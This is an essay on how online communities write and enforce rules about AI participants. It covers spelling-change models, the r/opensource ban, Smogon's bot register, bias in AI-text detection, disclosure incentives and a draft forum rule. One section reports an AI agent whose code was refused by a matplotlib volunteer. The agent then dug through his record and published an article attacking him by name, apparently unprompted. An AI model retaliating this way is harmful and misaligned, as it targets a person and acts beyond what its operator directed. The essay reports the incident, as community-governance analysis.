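In their model, a share *c* of writers always use one form, whatever others do. Of the remaining writers, a share γ (gamma) follow the authority and the others copy the mix of forms already in print. If *n* is the share of uses that take the new form and the committed writers favour it, then a year later

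n(t + 1) = (1 − c)(1 − γ)n(t) + (1 − c)γE + c

where E is 1 if the authority backs the new form and ½ if it is neutral. If the committed writers prefer the old form, the final *c* drops out. The table gives the fitted values, and the last column shows how long the equation then takes to carry a new form from 50% to 75% of uses.

| Change | γ | c | Committed writers favour | Years from 50% to 75% |
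|---|---|---|---|---|
| Academy reforms | 0.2 | 0.006 | Old form | 3 |
| American dictionary spellings | 0.02 | 0.003 | Old form | 49 |
| *Sólo* replacing *solo* ("only") | 0.003 | 0.02 | New form | 37 |
| *-ra* replacing *-se* | Almost 0 | 0.005 | New form | 138 |

Official reforms are clearly faster. The other changes are harder to tell apart because *c* and γ have interchangeable effects on the term (1 − c)(1 − γ), which sets how quickly a curve approaches its final level. That term is about 0.977 for both the dictionary spellings and *sólo*. Their curves differ only in where they level off, at 87% and 94% respectively, which a community can't observe halfway through a change. Amato and colleagues knew the history and sorted the cases before fitting the model. Someone with only a smooth curve could not tell whether a respected guide or a stubborn minority had produced it.

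Comparing many parts of a community gives better evidence. The Academy's spellings all switched around the year of the reform, whether the words were common or rare. Each American spelling overtook the British one at its own time, *behavior* almost a century before *behaviors*. The Spanish verbs gradually changed together over two centuries.

Suppose a project wants to know how a standard tag for disclosing AI assistance is spreading through its 20 repositories. If use of the tag jumps in all of them within weeks of a new rule, the rule probably caused it. If repositories switch one at a time after a popular template or a well-known maintainer recommends the tag, an informal authority is the more likely cause. If use rises by about a percentage point a month in nearly every repository and no particular event explains it, the project should look for a few contributors who always use the tag.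 The project can track use by month instead of by year because the pattern matters, not the pace.

In the Spanish data, the new spelling already accounted for 42% of uses on average in the year of a reform, so the Academy was partly confirming a change under way. The project should therefore also look at the months before its rule. Old spellings lingered for decades, mainly in reprints and historical documents. Similarly, a count that includes old posts will make a change look slower than it is.

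The comparison fails when people care about the outcome. Hardly anyone thinks the spelling *centre* is wrong in the way some Wikipedians think an AI-generated article is wrong. In the equation, a form's use only moves towards one final level, so the equation can't describe a community that allows AI accounts for a year and then bans them.

### The changes that never happened

Amato and colleagues say they studied only changes that occurred, but their chronology of American spelling includes one failure, President Theodore Roosevelt's 1906 order imposing simplified spellings on official documents. Congress objected, Roosevelt backed down within months, and forms such as *kist* and *thoroly* never caught on. Including such failed attempts in the study would probably make formal authority look less powerful than the three-year figure suggests.

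Google Glass, a computer worn like spectacles with a camera beside the eye, met resistance before most people had seen one. A Seattle bar, the 5 Point, banned it in March 2013. The owner said people go there to be anonymous and left alone, as quoted in TelecomTV's *Seattle bar is first venue to ban Google Glass spy specs*. Caesars Palace did not let gamblers use it because gaming regulations prohibit computers and recording devices, according to TechCentral.ie's *Google Glass, other wearables banned from US cinemas*. In October 2014 the American film industry required audiences to switch off all wearable devices, as Mangalindan (2014) reported in *Movie theaters*. Google stopped selling Glass to the public a few months later.

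The bans explain little of that, since Glass was an expensive prototype with few owners. A better test came when camera glasses returned as a popular product. Sales of Meta's glasses tripled in a year to more than seven million, InternetUA reported in August 2026, while the British pub chain Wetherspoons was restricting filming and a theatre group planned to ask audiences to take the glasses off. Reuters' *UK cinemas restricting Meta AI and other smart glasses over piracy concerns* (2026) adds that courts in England and Wales ban their use. By November, Parvez's *Some places have already banned AI glasses* (2026) described a growing list of such places. The norm against wearing the glasses in certain rooms survived even though millions of people bought them. AI note-takers raise a similar objection because they also record people who didn't choose to be recorded, and their popularity in offices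 won't necessarily make them welcome everywhere.

Cases like Glass are easy to leave out of a list of precedents. Suppose 100 new practices meet resistance and 20 are eventually accepted, and that histories record 16 of those 20, because people still live with the result, but only 8 of the other 80. A reader will find 24 cases, two-thirds of which ended in acceptance, when the true figure is one in five. Anyone who says that people always object to new technology and then get used to it may be generalising from such a list. The examples known to advocates of bans are skewed too, towards bans that worked. Ireland's smoking ban is famous, but few people know that the air in Polish and Slovak pubs still contained a good deal of nicotine after their bans, a finding that *Challenges for the smoking ban in Israeli pubs and bars* notes.

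The remedy is to start with a list made before the outcomes were known, such as every bot proposed on Wikipedia in one month. Within weeks of HagermanBot's launch, another operator released PocKleanBot without approval. It left messages asking people to tidy up articles they had edited, and Wikipedia promptly banned it. Farmbrough proposed the same opt-out that had just saved HagermanBot, and the approvals group made it a condition of approval, but the operator withdrew the bot.

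## How to write and enforce a rule on AI participants

Wikipedia could offer PocKleanBot's operator a compromise because it already had an option between welcoming a bot and banning it. A community deciding about AI participants has at least six options, which the table lists roughly from loosest to strictest.

| Option | What moderators have to do | How failure shows |
|---|---|---|
| No rule on AI | Settle each dispute under the general rules | Moderators decide similar cases differently |
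| Disclosure | Say what needs a label, and remind people who forget | Labels are rare although AI text seems common |
| A person approves each contribution | Ask contributors about their work | Contributors can't explain what they posted |
| Registration of agents | Check operators, keep a list, block agents that stray | The trouble comes from accounts that aren't on the list |
| A separate space for AI | Move misplaced posts and look after a second space | The space is empty, or AI posts keep appearing outside it |
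| Full ban | Detect AI text and hear appeals | Members accuse one another, and moderators can't settle the cases |

Having no AI rule works for a community whose general rules already cover the harm, as Wikipedia's bot rules did with TomWikiAssist. A disclosure rule is easy to write and lets readers decide whether to skip labelled posts. Requiring a person to approve each contribution, as matplotlib does, shifts the work of checking back to whoever benefits from the post. A moderator can test whether a person did that work by asking a follow-up question, but this is less reliable now that contributors can paste the question into a chatbot.

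Registration gives moderators a person to contact when an agent misbehaves, which is the main strength of Wikipedia's approval system for bots. A separate space lets members who enjoy AI participants interact with them without imposing them on everyone else.

A full ban is the easiest rule to state, and it may be the only one that works for members who come for human company. But the rule has to define "human-only". Matias (2026) notes that the term can mean several things, and that automation spares moderators some of the distress of reviewing disturbing material. Checking who belongs is also laborious. Some Black online communities have asked people to submit photographs of their skin or to apply as allies, and reviewing the applications took a lot of time and energy.

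Bans also move people elsewhere. After the code-hosting site Codeberg banned projects generated by language models in July 2026, a commenter on Slashdot complained that developers who had left GitHub for Codeberg would have to move again. A community that is unsure about a ban can make it temporary. In April 2026 the Reddit forum r/programming banned posts about language models for a trial of two to four weeks, according to Tom's Hardware's *The largest programming community on Reddit just banned all content*. That ban covered a topic, not AI participants, but a trial period would work for either.

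### The r/opensource ban

On 24 October 2026 Wolvereness, a moderator of r/opensource, Reddit's largest forum for open-source software, announced that the forum would no longer accept any project that "uses AI, is made by AI, or is intended for AI". The moderator's reason was that AI in its present form was "incongruent" with the community (Velasco 2026, *Reddit Open Source Forum Bans AI And Demands Users Speak English*).

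The same post set conditions for software without AI. Zorz (2026) reports in *r/opensource bans AI projects, and solo devs go down with them* that a project now had to be at least a year old, with active maintenance, an existing community and "subjectively 3+" contributors. The poster needed a Reddit account at least a year old with significant contributions. Registered nonprofits could ask in advance to skip these minimums. Anyone else who tried to post and then asked the moderators for an exception would be permanently banned. Wolvereness estimated that 20 such messages arrived every day.

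People who didn't speak English should "find a different community", because the moderators could not tell AI-written posts from AI-translated ones.

One developer replied that a package they had maintained alone for nine years without AI no longer qualified. More than a dozen people asked whether the forum now excluded the Linux kernel, since its founder Linus Torvalds uses AI. When someone asked how moderators would distinguish AI-generated projects from those that only use a language model to look for bugs, Wolvereness answered that there was "no 'objective' way" to apply the policy.

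Another moderator, Dan Brown, had learned of the changes from automatic notifications and publicly objected to the language rule. Brown left the team on 26 October, citing the escalating dispute and stress, according to *Reddit's open-source AI ban is punishing the independent developers* (Popular AI, 2026), a newsletter article critical of the ban. The same day, Wolvereness promised adjustments and said Linux would remain welcome. Wolvereness had also suggested that incidental features such as automatic captions might be acceptable.

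Members had already begun to leave. PC Format's *Moderatorzy Reddita zakazują projektów open source z AI* (2026) reported a rival forum on 26 October, and Popular AI named two, r/TrueOpenSource and r/OpenSourceAIAllowed. As of 27 October, the promised adjustments had still not made clear which smaller projects could post.

Some of the faults were in what the rules required. "Uses AI" covers a program that a chatbot wrote, one whose author asked a chatbot to check a function, and one that offers speech recognition. These raise different worries, and a forum might accept one and refuse another. Smith (2026) argues in *Reddit's r/opensource AI Ban Targets the Wrong Problem* that the more important question is how to enforce quality and accountability without banning developers' tools. The requirement of three contributors measured popularity instead of quality. As Popular AI points out, it also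 kept young projects from using the forum to find the collaborators they needed to qualify. Because AI is hard to detect, the language rule excluded the people whose posts were hardest to judge.

The minimum age for projects was more sensible. It keeps out software that somebody generated over a weekend, and a moderator can check it in seconds without deciding whether anyone used AI. By itself, it might have removed much of the flood without starting an argument about Linux.

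The way r/opensource made and enforced its rules caused separate harm. Brown's objection suggests that showing a draft to the other moderators could have removed or softened the language rule before anyone outside saw it. Banning people for requesting exceptions made it harder to learn where the rules had gone wrong. Reassuring Linux afterwards, without giving small projects a test they could apply to themselves, made it look as if the rules depended on a project's reputation. The lack of an objective test was not itself a fault, since moderators use their judgement every day, but people need to be able to ask for a second opinion on those decisions.

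The protest doesn't prove that most members opposed the ban. People the rules shut out had a strong reason to comment, while members who were tired of AI projects could enjoy having fewer without commenting. Brown also credited Wolvereness with most of the difficult moderation work, so the harshness may partly reflect one volunteer's exhaustion.

### Smogon's rule in stages

In the same month, Smogon, a forum for competitive Pokémon players, faced a different kind of AI participant. Smogon's members play one another on Pokémon Showdown, a website that ranks them on ladders. In the forum thread *Jaxcalibur*, a developer had announced a bot that reached first place on one ladder.

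The staff responded with Smogon's *Initial policy on bots*, which they called a starting point that would change with technology and community opinion. They considered bots inevitable and would "rather be working with bot developers than forcing them underground". Members who wanted to play against bots should be able to, but nobody should have to, because many people come to play against other people. The staff therefore decided to make bot registration compulsory. Running an unregistered bot would become an offence that could lead to a ban, once the register existed and the staff had advertised it widely.

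The register would protect the parts of the site that depend on human play, including the ladder results that qualify players to vote on which Pokémon to ban and the statistics on which Pokémon people use. A bot that plays thousands of games could distort both without cheating in any single game. Nothing changed for tournaments, because existing rules already prohibited outside help.

Smogon published its reasons and intended direction before it enforced anything new, and said which details were missing. Unlike r/opensource, it also distinguished between uses of AI. But members could not reply in the announcement thread, and staff invited questions by private message, so this was not a model of open consultation either. In late November, weeks after the announcement, Smogon still displayed a notice directing members to the thread for the latest staff updates. The notice shows that staff kept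 members informed, but it doesn't show whether the register worked.

The approach also suits Smogon unusually well because people who build strong bots usually want recognition for them, and registering takes little effort. Covert operators won't register, so against them the approach mainly makes accounts easier to ban once moderators have found them.

### Judging by style

Most rules on AI text eventually require a moderator to decide whether a person wrote something. In an early study of how moderators do this, *"There Has To Be a Lot That We're Missing"* (2023), Lloyd, Reagle and Naaman interviewed fifteen Reddit moderators. The moderators worried that AI text would lower the quality of posts, harm relations between members and make the community harder to govern. They limited the disruption somewhat by working with members to clarify norms. Enforcement was harder because it relied on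 clues that were slow to apply and often wrong, and as the title suggests, the moderators could not know how much they had missed.

Later evidence suggests that some people can detect AI text well. In *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks are accurate and robust detectors of AI-generated text*, Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025) asked people to classify 300 articles as human or AI-written. The majority vote of five heavy users of chatbots was wrong about only one article, even though some of the AI articles had been altered to avoid detection. But forum posts are much shorter than articles, and few forums can assign five experienced judges to each post. In Jones and colleagues' game, people could also no longer recognise GPT-5 once the researchers told it to write more like a person.

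Errors matter more than the overall accuracy suggests, because people write most posts. Suppose a moderator judges by style whether AI wrote each of a forum's 1,000 posts in a month. AI wrote 50 of them, people writing in a second language wrote 100, and other members wrote 850.

| Who wrote the posts | Posts | Share the moderator flags | Posts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 50 | 70% | 35 |
| People writing in a second language | 100 | 15% | 15 |
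| Other members | 850 | 2% | 17 |

Of the 67 flagged posts, people wrote 32, so almost half the accusations were false. Second-language writers wrote about a tenth of the human posts but received nearly half of the false accusations. These rates are invented, but there is evidence that detection software puts such writers at higher risk. Liang and colleagues ran seven detection programs on 91 essays from an English exam for foreign students in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (2023). On average, the programs wrongly attributed 61% of the essays to AI, but they made hardly any mistakes on essays by American schoolchildren. The programs looked for predictable wording, and people with a smaller vocabulary write more predictably. Detectors have changed since then, but a human reader who distrusts correct, formal, slightly stiff English could easily make the same mistake.

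Second-language writers also have the best reason to use AI for translation or correction. A rule that ignores this makes them choose between sounding clumsy and risking a ban. Some software projects that ban AI text therefore let people use AI to translate their comments into English.

A member falsely accused of using a chatbot can rarely prove otherwise, so a moderator does better to raise a problem the member can answer. "This command doesn't exist in version 3; did you run it?" is a fair question whoever wrote the post, and someone who ran the command can say what happened. If the post is wrong or empty, the moderator can remove it for that reason without deciding who wrote it.

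### When a refused agent retaliates

Refusing an agent can have bad personal consequences even when the rule is clear and the decision correct. In February 2026 the agent MJ Rathbun offered matplotlib a small change meant to make the software faster. The project had reserved the task as a first exercise for new human contributors, so the agent's offer defeated the task's purpose even if the code was good. Scott Shambaugh, the volunteer who closed the request, later wrote about the incident on The Shamblog.

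The agent then published an article that accused Shambaugh by name of prejudice against AI and of protecting his own position. It had searched his record of contributions for material to support the charge. After people criticised the article, the agent posted an apology. Shambaugh reported that an anonymous person later came forward as the operator and said the agent had written the article without being told to.

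Matplotlib's rule could not have prevented this, because the agent published the article elsewhere. A community can still make retaliation less personal. Moderators can refuse agents with a standard message from a shared account, and keep records so that another volunteer can take over a dispute. Registration would help more, because an operator moderators can reach has a reason to restrain the agent. Shambaugh had nobody to complain to about MJ Rathbun until its operator appeared.

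### How a disclosure rule defeats itself

A disclosure rule relies on the people it covers to report themselves. If labels bring cold replies and lower ratings, people lose by obeying the rule. Across 13 experiments, *The transparency dilemma* (Schilke and Reimann, 2025) found that people trusted those who disclosed their use of AI less than those who did not. Trust fell further when somebody else exposed the use.

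A member who cares only about reputation will disclose when

d < q × s

where d is the reputation lost by disclosing, q is the chance that others discover undisclosed use, and s is the reputation lost if they do. If a label costs 2 points and moderators discover one case in ten, the penalty for hiding has to exceed 20 points. The forum could set it that high, but it would fall on falsely accused members too. If the forum instead reduces the cost of a label to half a point, a penalty of just over 5 points is enough.

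Many people disclose AI use because they think it is right, even when it puts them at a disadvantage. But a disclosure rule can gradually discourage them, because the meaning of a label depends on who uses it. Suppose members post 100 AI-assisted answers a month, 80 of them properly checked, and at first label all 100. The table shows what happens if the careful members gradually stop labelling while the careless ones, whose AI use is easier to recognise, continue.

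| Careful answers with a label | Careless answers with a label | Share of labelled answers that are careless |
|---|---|---|
| 80 | 20 | 20% |
| 40 | 20 | 33% |
| 10 | 20 | 67% |

Readers' distrust of labelled answers becomes increasingly justified, even though nobody's AI-assisted work has got worse. This gives the remaining careful members another reason to stop labelling theirs.

To protect people who disclose AI use, moderators should hold labelled and unlabelled answers to the same standard, and never remove an answer only because it has a label. This needs particular attention in software projects, since many close suspected AI slop with little or no review. Moderators should also require a label only where it gives readers useful information. If members have to report every AI spelling correction, nearly every post will carry a label, or most people will ignore the rule. Members who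 disclose AI use late should face no penalty the first time. It also helps if moderators and respected members label their own posts, so that readers stop associating labels with newcomers who cut corners.

Even with these protections, a programming forum can expect more honest labels than a support group, because people mind AI-written code less than AI-written personal messages.

### What members think of moderators who add rules

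Moderators who hesitate to write a rule for fear of seeming heavy-handed can take some reassurance from *Reddit Rules and Rulers* (Leibmann, Weld and colleagues, 2025), which compared about 67,500 rules from 5,225 Reddit communities with what members wrote about how moderators ran them. Members' opinion of the moderators improved immediately after a community added a rule, but the improvement faded after six months. Rules about who may take part, how to format and tag posts, and commercial activity were most strongly associated with favourable opinions. Registration requirements for AI participants resemble the first kind of rule, and disclosure labels resemble the second.

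The association may partly reflect timing, since communities often add rules when something has gone wrong, and complaints might have died down anyway. The r/opensource rules also covered who may take part and what they may post, yet they caused a revolt, so a rule's subject can't make up for harsh wording and a careless procedure.

### A draft rule for the invented forum

Suppose the moderators of the invented forum have confirmed, by privately polling a random sample, that 60% of members would accept labelled AI accounts that answer questions. They want to admit the accounts without driving away the other 40%. When the code-hosting service SourceHut (2026) was reconsidering its terms on language models, it looked to its mission statement for guidance. The moderators can likewise start from the forum's purpose. Each clause below is followed by its reason.

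1. "This forum exists so that people can help one another. AI accounts may answer questions in the help section and may not post elsewhere." Members who come for company keep most of the forum to themselves, and moderators have a purpose to return to when a case fits none of the other clauses.

2. "Anyone asking a question may mark it 'people only'." The 400 members who object can avoid AI answers to their own questions without having to argue with anybody. Nobody needs to justify the choice, which spares people who object privately but dislike speaking up.

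3. "Each AI account must be registered before it posts, with a visible label and an operator whom moderators can reach. An operator may register one account, which may post up to ten answers a day." Moderators know whom to contact, and a person could plausibly read ten answers a day. The limit also avoids HagermanBot's problem of scale.

4. "AI accounts may not vote, take part in polls or earn reputation points." AI accounts could otherwise distort polls as the forty extra accounts did. Withholding points is the compromise that chess organisers reached over prizes.

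5. "You may use AI to help write an answer if you have checked it and can discuss it. Say so if AI wrote a substantial part. Spelling, grammar and translation need no label." The person who posts remains responsible, and people writing in a second language can use the help they need without marking themselves out.

6. "We judge labelled and unlabelled answers by the same standard. If you forget a label, we will remind you the first time. We may suspend members who repeatedly hide AI use, and we will ban unregistered AI accounts." Honest members lose as little as possible, and the heaviest penalty falls on operators who evade the register.

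7. "We will not remove a post only because it sounds like AI. Please report concerns privately instead of accusing people in a thread. Before we suspend anyone, we will ask them about the post, and a different moderator will hear any appeal." A wrong guess then costs a member a question instead of an account. Covert agents will sometimes benefit from this patience, which is the price of not banning people for their prose.

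8. "Moderators may make exceptions and will publish them. Asking for one is never an offence." Requests for exceptions show where the rule is misfiring, and publishing the answers lets a newcomer expect the same treatment as a well-known member.

9. "This rule ends after six months unless a majority in a private random sample of members votes to renew it." By then the goodwill that often follows a new rule should have faded, and members will have used the accounts instead of imagining them. Without an end date, the forum could keep the accounts merely because opponents thought themselves alone. The moderators should also publish how many appeals succeeded and how many questions carried the "people only" mark. If that share climbs from 10% to 50%, many members who accepted the accounts in principle have found that they would rather hear from people.

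## How to change a norm: information, example, platform design and law

The draft rule is based on a private poll in which 60% of members said they would accept labelled AI accounts, although members had guessed 35%. Publishing that result might change the norm before the rule takes effect. Respected members can also change a norm by adopting the new behaviour first, platforms can change it by altering what their software shows or makes easy, and lawmakers can change it by passing a law. Communities can use all four methods to admit AI participants or to keep them out.

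### Information

People who keep quiet because they misjudge their group's opinion may act once they learn what it really is. The best evidence for this is *Misperceived Social Norms* (Bursztyn, González and Yanagizawa-Drott, 2020), a study of 500 married men aged 18 to 35 in Riyadh. They attended sessions of 30 men from the same area, and the average man knew about half of the others. Privately, 87% agreed that women should be allowed to work outside the home, but about three-quarters underestimated how many in their session agreed.

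The researchers told a random half of the men the true number. Each man then chose between a gift card and signing his wife up for a job-matching app. Of the men who were told the number, 32% chose the app, compared with 23% of those who weren't. The increase came from men who had underestimated the other men's support. Three to five months later, 16% of the informed men said their wives had applied for a job outside the home, compared with 6% of the rest. The study was too small to show whether more of the wives had found work.

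A survey company then tried the same idea on about 300 women who had shown interest in interviewing people by phone from home. It offered them a choice between that job and a better-paid one interviewing people in shopping malls. Of the women who received no extra information, 18% chose the malls. Of those who learned that 82% of young married Saudi men supported women working outside the home, 33% chose the malls, and more of them turned up to do the work.

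Information has done much less to increase climate donations. *Correcting climate ‘misperceptions’ may not boost climate action* (Milligan, 2026) describes five surveys by Kevin Tiede and colleagues of more than 5,000 people in Germany and the United States. In the first, 37% said they would give 1% of their household income to the conservation charity WWF, but only 4% did when they had the chance. In two later surveys, the researchers told some participants that 68% of people were willing to give, others that 4% had actually given, and the rest nothing. The 68% figure made people more willing to give in principle, but neither figure had an obvious effect on what they gave.

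Another German study, summarised in the University of Exeter's *Learning about public consensus on climate change*, also found that telling people about public support did not meaningfully change their own beliefs or intentions. But Andre, Boneva and colleagues (2024) found a small effect on donations in *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*. They asked American adults to divide $450 between themselves and a climate charity. On average, participants guessed that 61% of Americans think people should try to fight global warming. Those who learned that the figure was 79% gave about $16 (6%) more.

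The most likely reason for the difference is that the Saudi men faced fewer other obstacles. Most of them already approved of women working, so other men's opinions were a large part of what held them back. Someone who would have to give up 1% of their income has another reason to refuse, and poll results don't remove it. The experiments also differed in other ways. For example, the Saudi men learned about neighbours, while the donors learned about strangers. In the University of Erfurt's *New study on climate action published*, Tiede similarly recommends removing practical hurdles for people who already agree.

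Speaking up for the AI accounts is closer to the Saudi choice, because its main drawback is disapproval. If publishing the poll persuaded 9% of the 480 silent supporters to speak up, the same increase as among the Saudi men, those 43 people would raise open support from 12% to about 16%. The members who were waiting for 15% would then join, open support would just pass 25%, and most of the remaining supporters would follow until it reached 60%. If the poll persuaded only 3% of them, open support would stop at about 13%. Reviewing the AI accounts' answers is more like donating, because it takes time even if everyone approves.

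Information can also discourage people who had overestimated support. In *Pluralistic ignorance and climate policies*, Galdikiene, Jaraite and Kajackaite told about half of 1,587 Americans that 66% of registered voters supported a carbon tax. Everyone then divided $10 between themselves and a climate lobby group. People who had guessed below 66% gave about the same whether or not they were told the figure. Among people who had guessed 66% or more, those who weren't told gave $2.69 on average, and those who were told gave about $0.60 less. They may have welcomed a reason to keep the money, or not wanted to give more than other people did. Andre and colleagues found no such drop, so it doesn't always happen.

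The same information seemed to make people slightly more willing to talk. Participants named the lowest payment they would accept for a five-minute video discussion of climate policy with someone from their own party. The average was $14.20 without the information and about $1 to $1.60 lower with it, though only some analyses found the difference statistically significant. Republicans' average fell by roughly $4, and the effect did not differ clearly between supporters and opponents of the tax. Publishing a poll may therefore also encourage people who disagree with the majority to speak up.

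A moderator should look at how members' guesses are spread before publishing anything. In the invented forum, few members would guess above 60%, so few would be disappointed. In the reversed case, where 40% would accept the accounts and members guess 65%, publishing the true figure would weaken support for admitting them. That would be a good result if the forum was about to admit AI participants that most members did not want.

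Members' beliefs about what others think may also be more accurate in groups that talk about the subject. In another Saudi survey, men who often discussed women's work with friends and relatives misjudged others' opinions only slightly, while those who rarely discussed it misjudged them badly. The survey doesn't show that discussion made the men's beliefs more accurate, and in a forum where a loud minority does most of the talking, discussion might make members' beliefs less accurate. In theory, correcting these beliefs should also matter more in a tight culture, where people act mainly on what they think others approve of.

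### Corrections about AI

Most experiments that correct beliefs about AI use have studied companies. Cullen, Faia and colleagues (2025), in *The Innovation Race*, used a Bank of Italy survey of about 3,000 firms. On average, the firms underestimated their competitors' use of AI and robots by 24.6 percentage points. The researchers gave half of the firms the true rates. This raised the share that planned to adopt robots by 6.7 points but had no significant effect on plans to adopt AI, though the experiment could not rule out a modest one.

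Two other trials found that information had some effect. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) reports an experiment in a European Central Bank survey, where about 80% of firms underestimated how many similar firms had adopted AI. Information about competitors' past investments raised firms' expectations of future adoption by about 4 points and slightly increased their own planned investment. In *Belief Updating and AI Adoption*, Menkhoff gave German firms information about productivity gains from AI and about adoption in their industry. A year later, firms where the survey respondent had a lot of authority were more likely to have adopted AI.

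These firms learned what their competitors did, and a company may copy competitors because it fears losing business, whereas a forum member who stays silent usually fears a cold reply. So the trials show that people update their beliefs about AI use when they see reliable figures, but not that such figures would make a forum more or less tolerant.

Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues also tested information about harm in *Social dynamics of AI adoption in parents’ educational decisions*. They told parents about emerging evidence that unrestricted AI might weaken teenagers' skills. Parents became more worried about the long run and much more supportive of restrictions by schools, but were willing to pay almost as much for AI tools as before. A parent who gives up AI alone may put their child at a disadvantage, while a school rule applies to every child. Similarly, a forum that persuades its members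 that AI-assisted answers are harming it may see little change in their behaviour until it also changes its rules.

In the registered trial *Gaps in Generative AI Adoption*, Incekara-Hafalir and Li (2025) planned to ask 200 Australian university students about their own AI use and their beliefs about their peers and employers. The second stage, with 300 students, corrects beliefs about employers' demand for AI skills but not beliefs about peers. The registration, last updated in November 2025, gives no results. Another registered trial, *Firms' Reactions to Information about Workers' AI Acceptance*, is closer to the forum's problem because it concerns approval. It is designed to tell managers the true share of workers in their sector who accept AI.

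No published experiment seems to have tested whether correcting a community's beliefs about whether its members approve of AI participants changes what those members do. The moderators of a large forum could test this by polling members, privately sending the result to a random half of them, and counting a week later how many people in each half had spoken for or against the AI accounts. Members would tell each other the result, so a small difference between the halves might understate the effect.

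### Example

Members can see from an example what happens to someone who acts, which a poll of opinions doesn't show. If a respected member openly asks an AI account a question and nobody is rude about it, others learn that it is safe to do the same. If another respected member marks every question "people only", those who dislike the accounts learn that they can refuse AI replies without giving reasons.

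The largest recent study of whose example people follow is *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026), which tracked Microsoft's introduction of Copilot CLI, an AI coding agent, from January to April 2026. It compared software engineers whose colleagues had used the tool in the previous two weeks with those whose colleagues had not.

Their results are changes in odds, which sound larger than changes in probability. The table shows what they would mean for an engineer who otherwise had a 2% chance of trying the tool in a given week, which is an invented figure.

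| Who was already using the tool | Increase in the odds of trying it | Weekly chance of trying it |
|---|---|---|
| No colleagues | None | 2.0% |
| At least a quarter of the people who exchange code reviews with the engineer | 54% | 3.0% |
| The engineer's direct manager | 82% | 3.6% |
| More than a quarter of the people under the same manager's manager | 216% | 6.1% |

The rows cannot be compared directly, since one manager's use is not equivalent to use by a quarter of a department. The wider department may therefore not matter more than close colleagues or the boss, even though it appears to. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also did not assign anyone to see a colleague using the tool, so some of the pattern may have other causes. A department whose work suits the tool, or whose senior manager arranged a demonstration, would produce many new users at once even if nobody copied a colleague. The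 researchers allowed for differences between weeks and between large divisions, but could not allow for everything that people in the same department have in common.

Other people's example was more closely linked to engineers trying the tool than to their continuing to use it. Engineers' odds of still using it regularly over the first two weeks were only 22% higher when their direct manager used it, and 66% higher when the wider department did. In LeadDev's *AI-coding agents spread through peer pressure, not mandates* (2026), the software researcher Daniel Russo attributes trying a tool to social influence and continuing to use it to fit.

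Leading by example fails when people experience it as an order. Cat Hicks, a psychologist who studies software teams, told LeadDev that engineers who see colleagues adopt a tool may feel safe to learn, or may fear looking foolish if they don't join in. Short-term adoption figures look the same in both cases. Ranking people by usage makes the figures even less reliable, because people can use a tool just to appear in the ranking. Hicks advises leaders to show their failures as well as their successes and to judge results instead of usage.

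The Microsoft results support asking several members from different subforums to go first, because members who see the practice in many places may take it as normal for the whole forum. The moderators could invite supporters to report on the AI answers they received, including bad ones, and invite objectors to explain why they marked questions "people only". But if the moderators use AI agents while forbidding members to do so, members will conclude that the rule is about rank.

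### Platform design

Platforms affect norms by deciding what members can see and which choices take effort. Reddit's chief executive, Steve Huffman, set out the company's approach on 25 March 2026 in a post titled "Humans welcome (bots must wear name tags)". According to PPC Land's *Reddit bots threaten ad quality* (2026), accounts that use automation in permitted ways will carry an "App" label. Reddit also promised easier ways to report suspected bots, and said it was already removing an average of 100,000 bot accounts a day. Help Net Security's *Reddit declares war on bad bot activity* (2026) adds that labels had previously appeared on content from apps and would appear on account profiles from 31 March.

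Huffman said that Reddit would ask an account to prove that a person was behind it only if its behaviour looked automated. The lightest method is a passkey, which requires a physical action, such as touching a fingerprint reader. This shows that a person was there, but not that each account belongs to a different person, so one owner could approve all 40 of the accounts that distorted the forum's open poll. Proof-of-personhood services could close that gap. Reddit would use government identity documents only where a law requires them, as in the United Kingdom and Australia.

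Reddit enforces one norm everywhere, that a machine should not pass as a person, but deliberately lets each community decide how people may use AI, including to write text. Huffman called AI-assisted writing "part of how people will communicate in the future (albeit annoying)". Letting communities decide suits a site where art communities and programming communities want different things.

In July 2026, Reddit reported that its updated AI systems were preventing about 25,000 spam posts and comments a day (Hutchinson, 2026, *Reddit reports more than 23 million daily spam views*). MediaPost's *Reddit Infiltrated By Stealth AI In Brand Citation Race* (2026) reports that users' exposure to spam fell by 20% and that Reddit was removing nearly two million fake votes a day. The fake votes matter most for norms, because members use votes to judge what a community approves of. But these figures don't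 show whether the "App" label changed how people treat labelled accounts, or whether members now judge one another's opinions more accurately.

Labels can also make readers trust unlabelled accounts too much. Suppose a forum has 1,000 people and 100 AI accounts, 60 of them labelled. Only 40 of the 1,040 unlabelled accounts are AI, or about 4%. But if each of those 40 posts ten times as often as a person, a reader who takes a missing label as proof of a human author would misjudge 29% of the posts from unlabelled accounts.

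Verification can do more damage by wrongly flagging people. Some Reddit users feared that a wrongly flagged person would have to hand over biometric data or identity documents to get their account back. Others pointed out that people could report accounts whose opinions they dislike to try to trigger a check. A platform should therefore treat a burst of reports as a reason to look at an account's behaviour, but never let the number of reports alone trigger a check.

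Default settings can make the same opinions look like opposite norms. Suppose a forum has a "people only" box that closes a question to AI accounts, and only 10 in every 100 people asking questions care enough to change the default. If the box starts unticked and those 10 tick it, 10% of questions are closed to AI accounts. If it starts ticked and those 10 untick it, 90% are closed. Newcomers would see a forum that welcomes AI in the first case and rejects it in the second, though members care equally about the issue in both. The moderators should choose the default openly and should not cite the result as evidence of what members want.

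Design can also make objecting easier. A meeting tool could privately ask each attendee beforehand whether they accept an AI note-taker, and leave it out if anyone refuses, without naming the person. In a large company, though, one person could keep note-takers out of every meeting they attend, including those where a deaf colleague relies on the transcript. A separate online area for AI accounts avoids such vetoes, but it works only if people who want AI answers know it exists.

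### Law

A law can change what people believe others approve of even if it requires nothing of most of them. For *The Effect of a Supreme Court Decision Regarding Gay Marriage*, Tankard and Paluck (2017) surveyed the same 1,063 people five times around the US Supreme Court's June 2015 ruling that same-sex couples had the right to marry. After the ruling, respondents thought other Americans had become more supportive of same-sex marriage, but their own opinions had not changed. This was true of both liberals and conservatives, according to *The Supreme Court Overturned Roe. Will Americans’ Views Toward Abortion Change?*, a Behavioral Scientist article by members of the research team.

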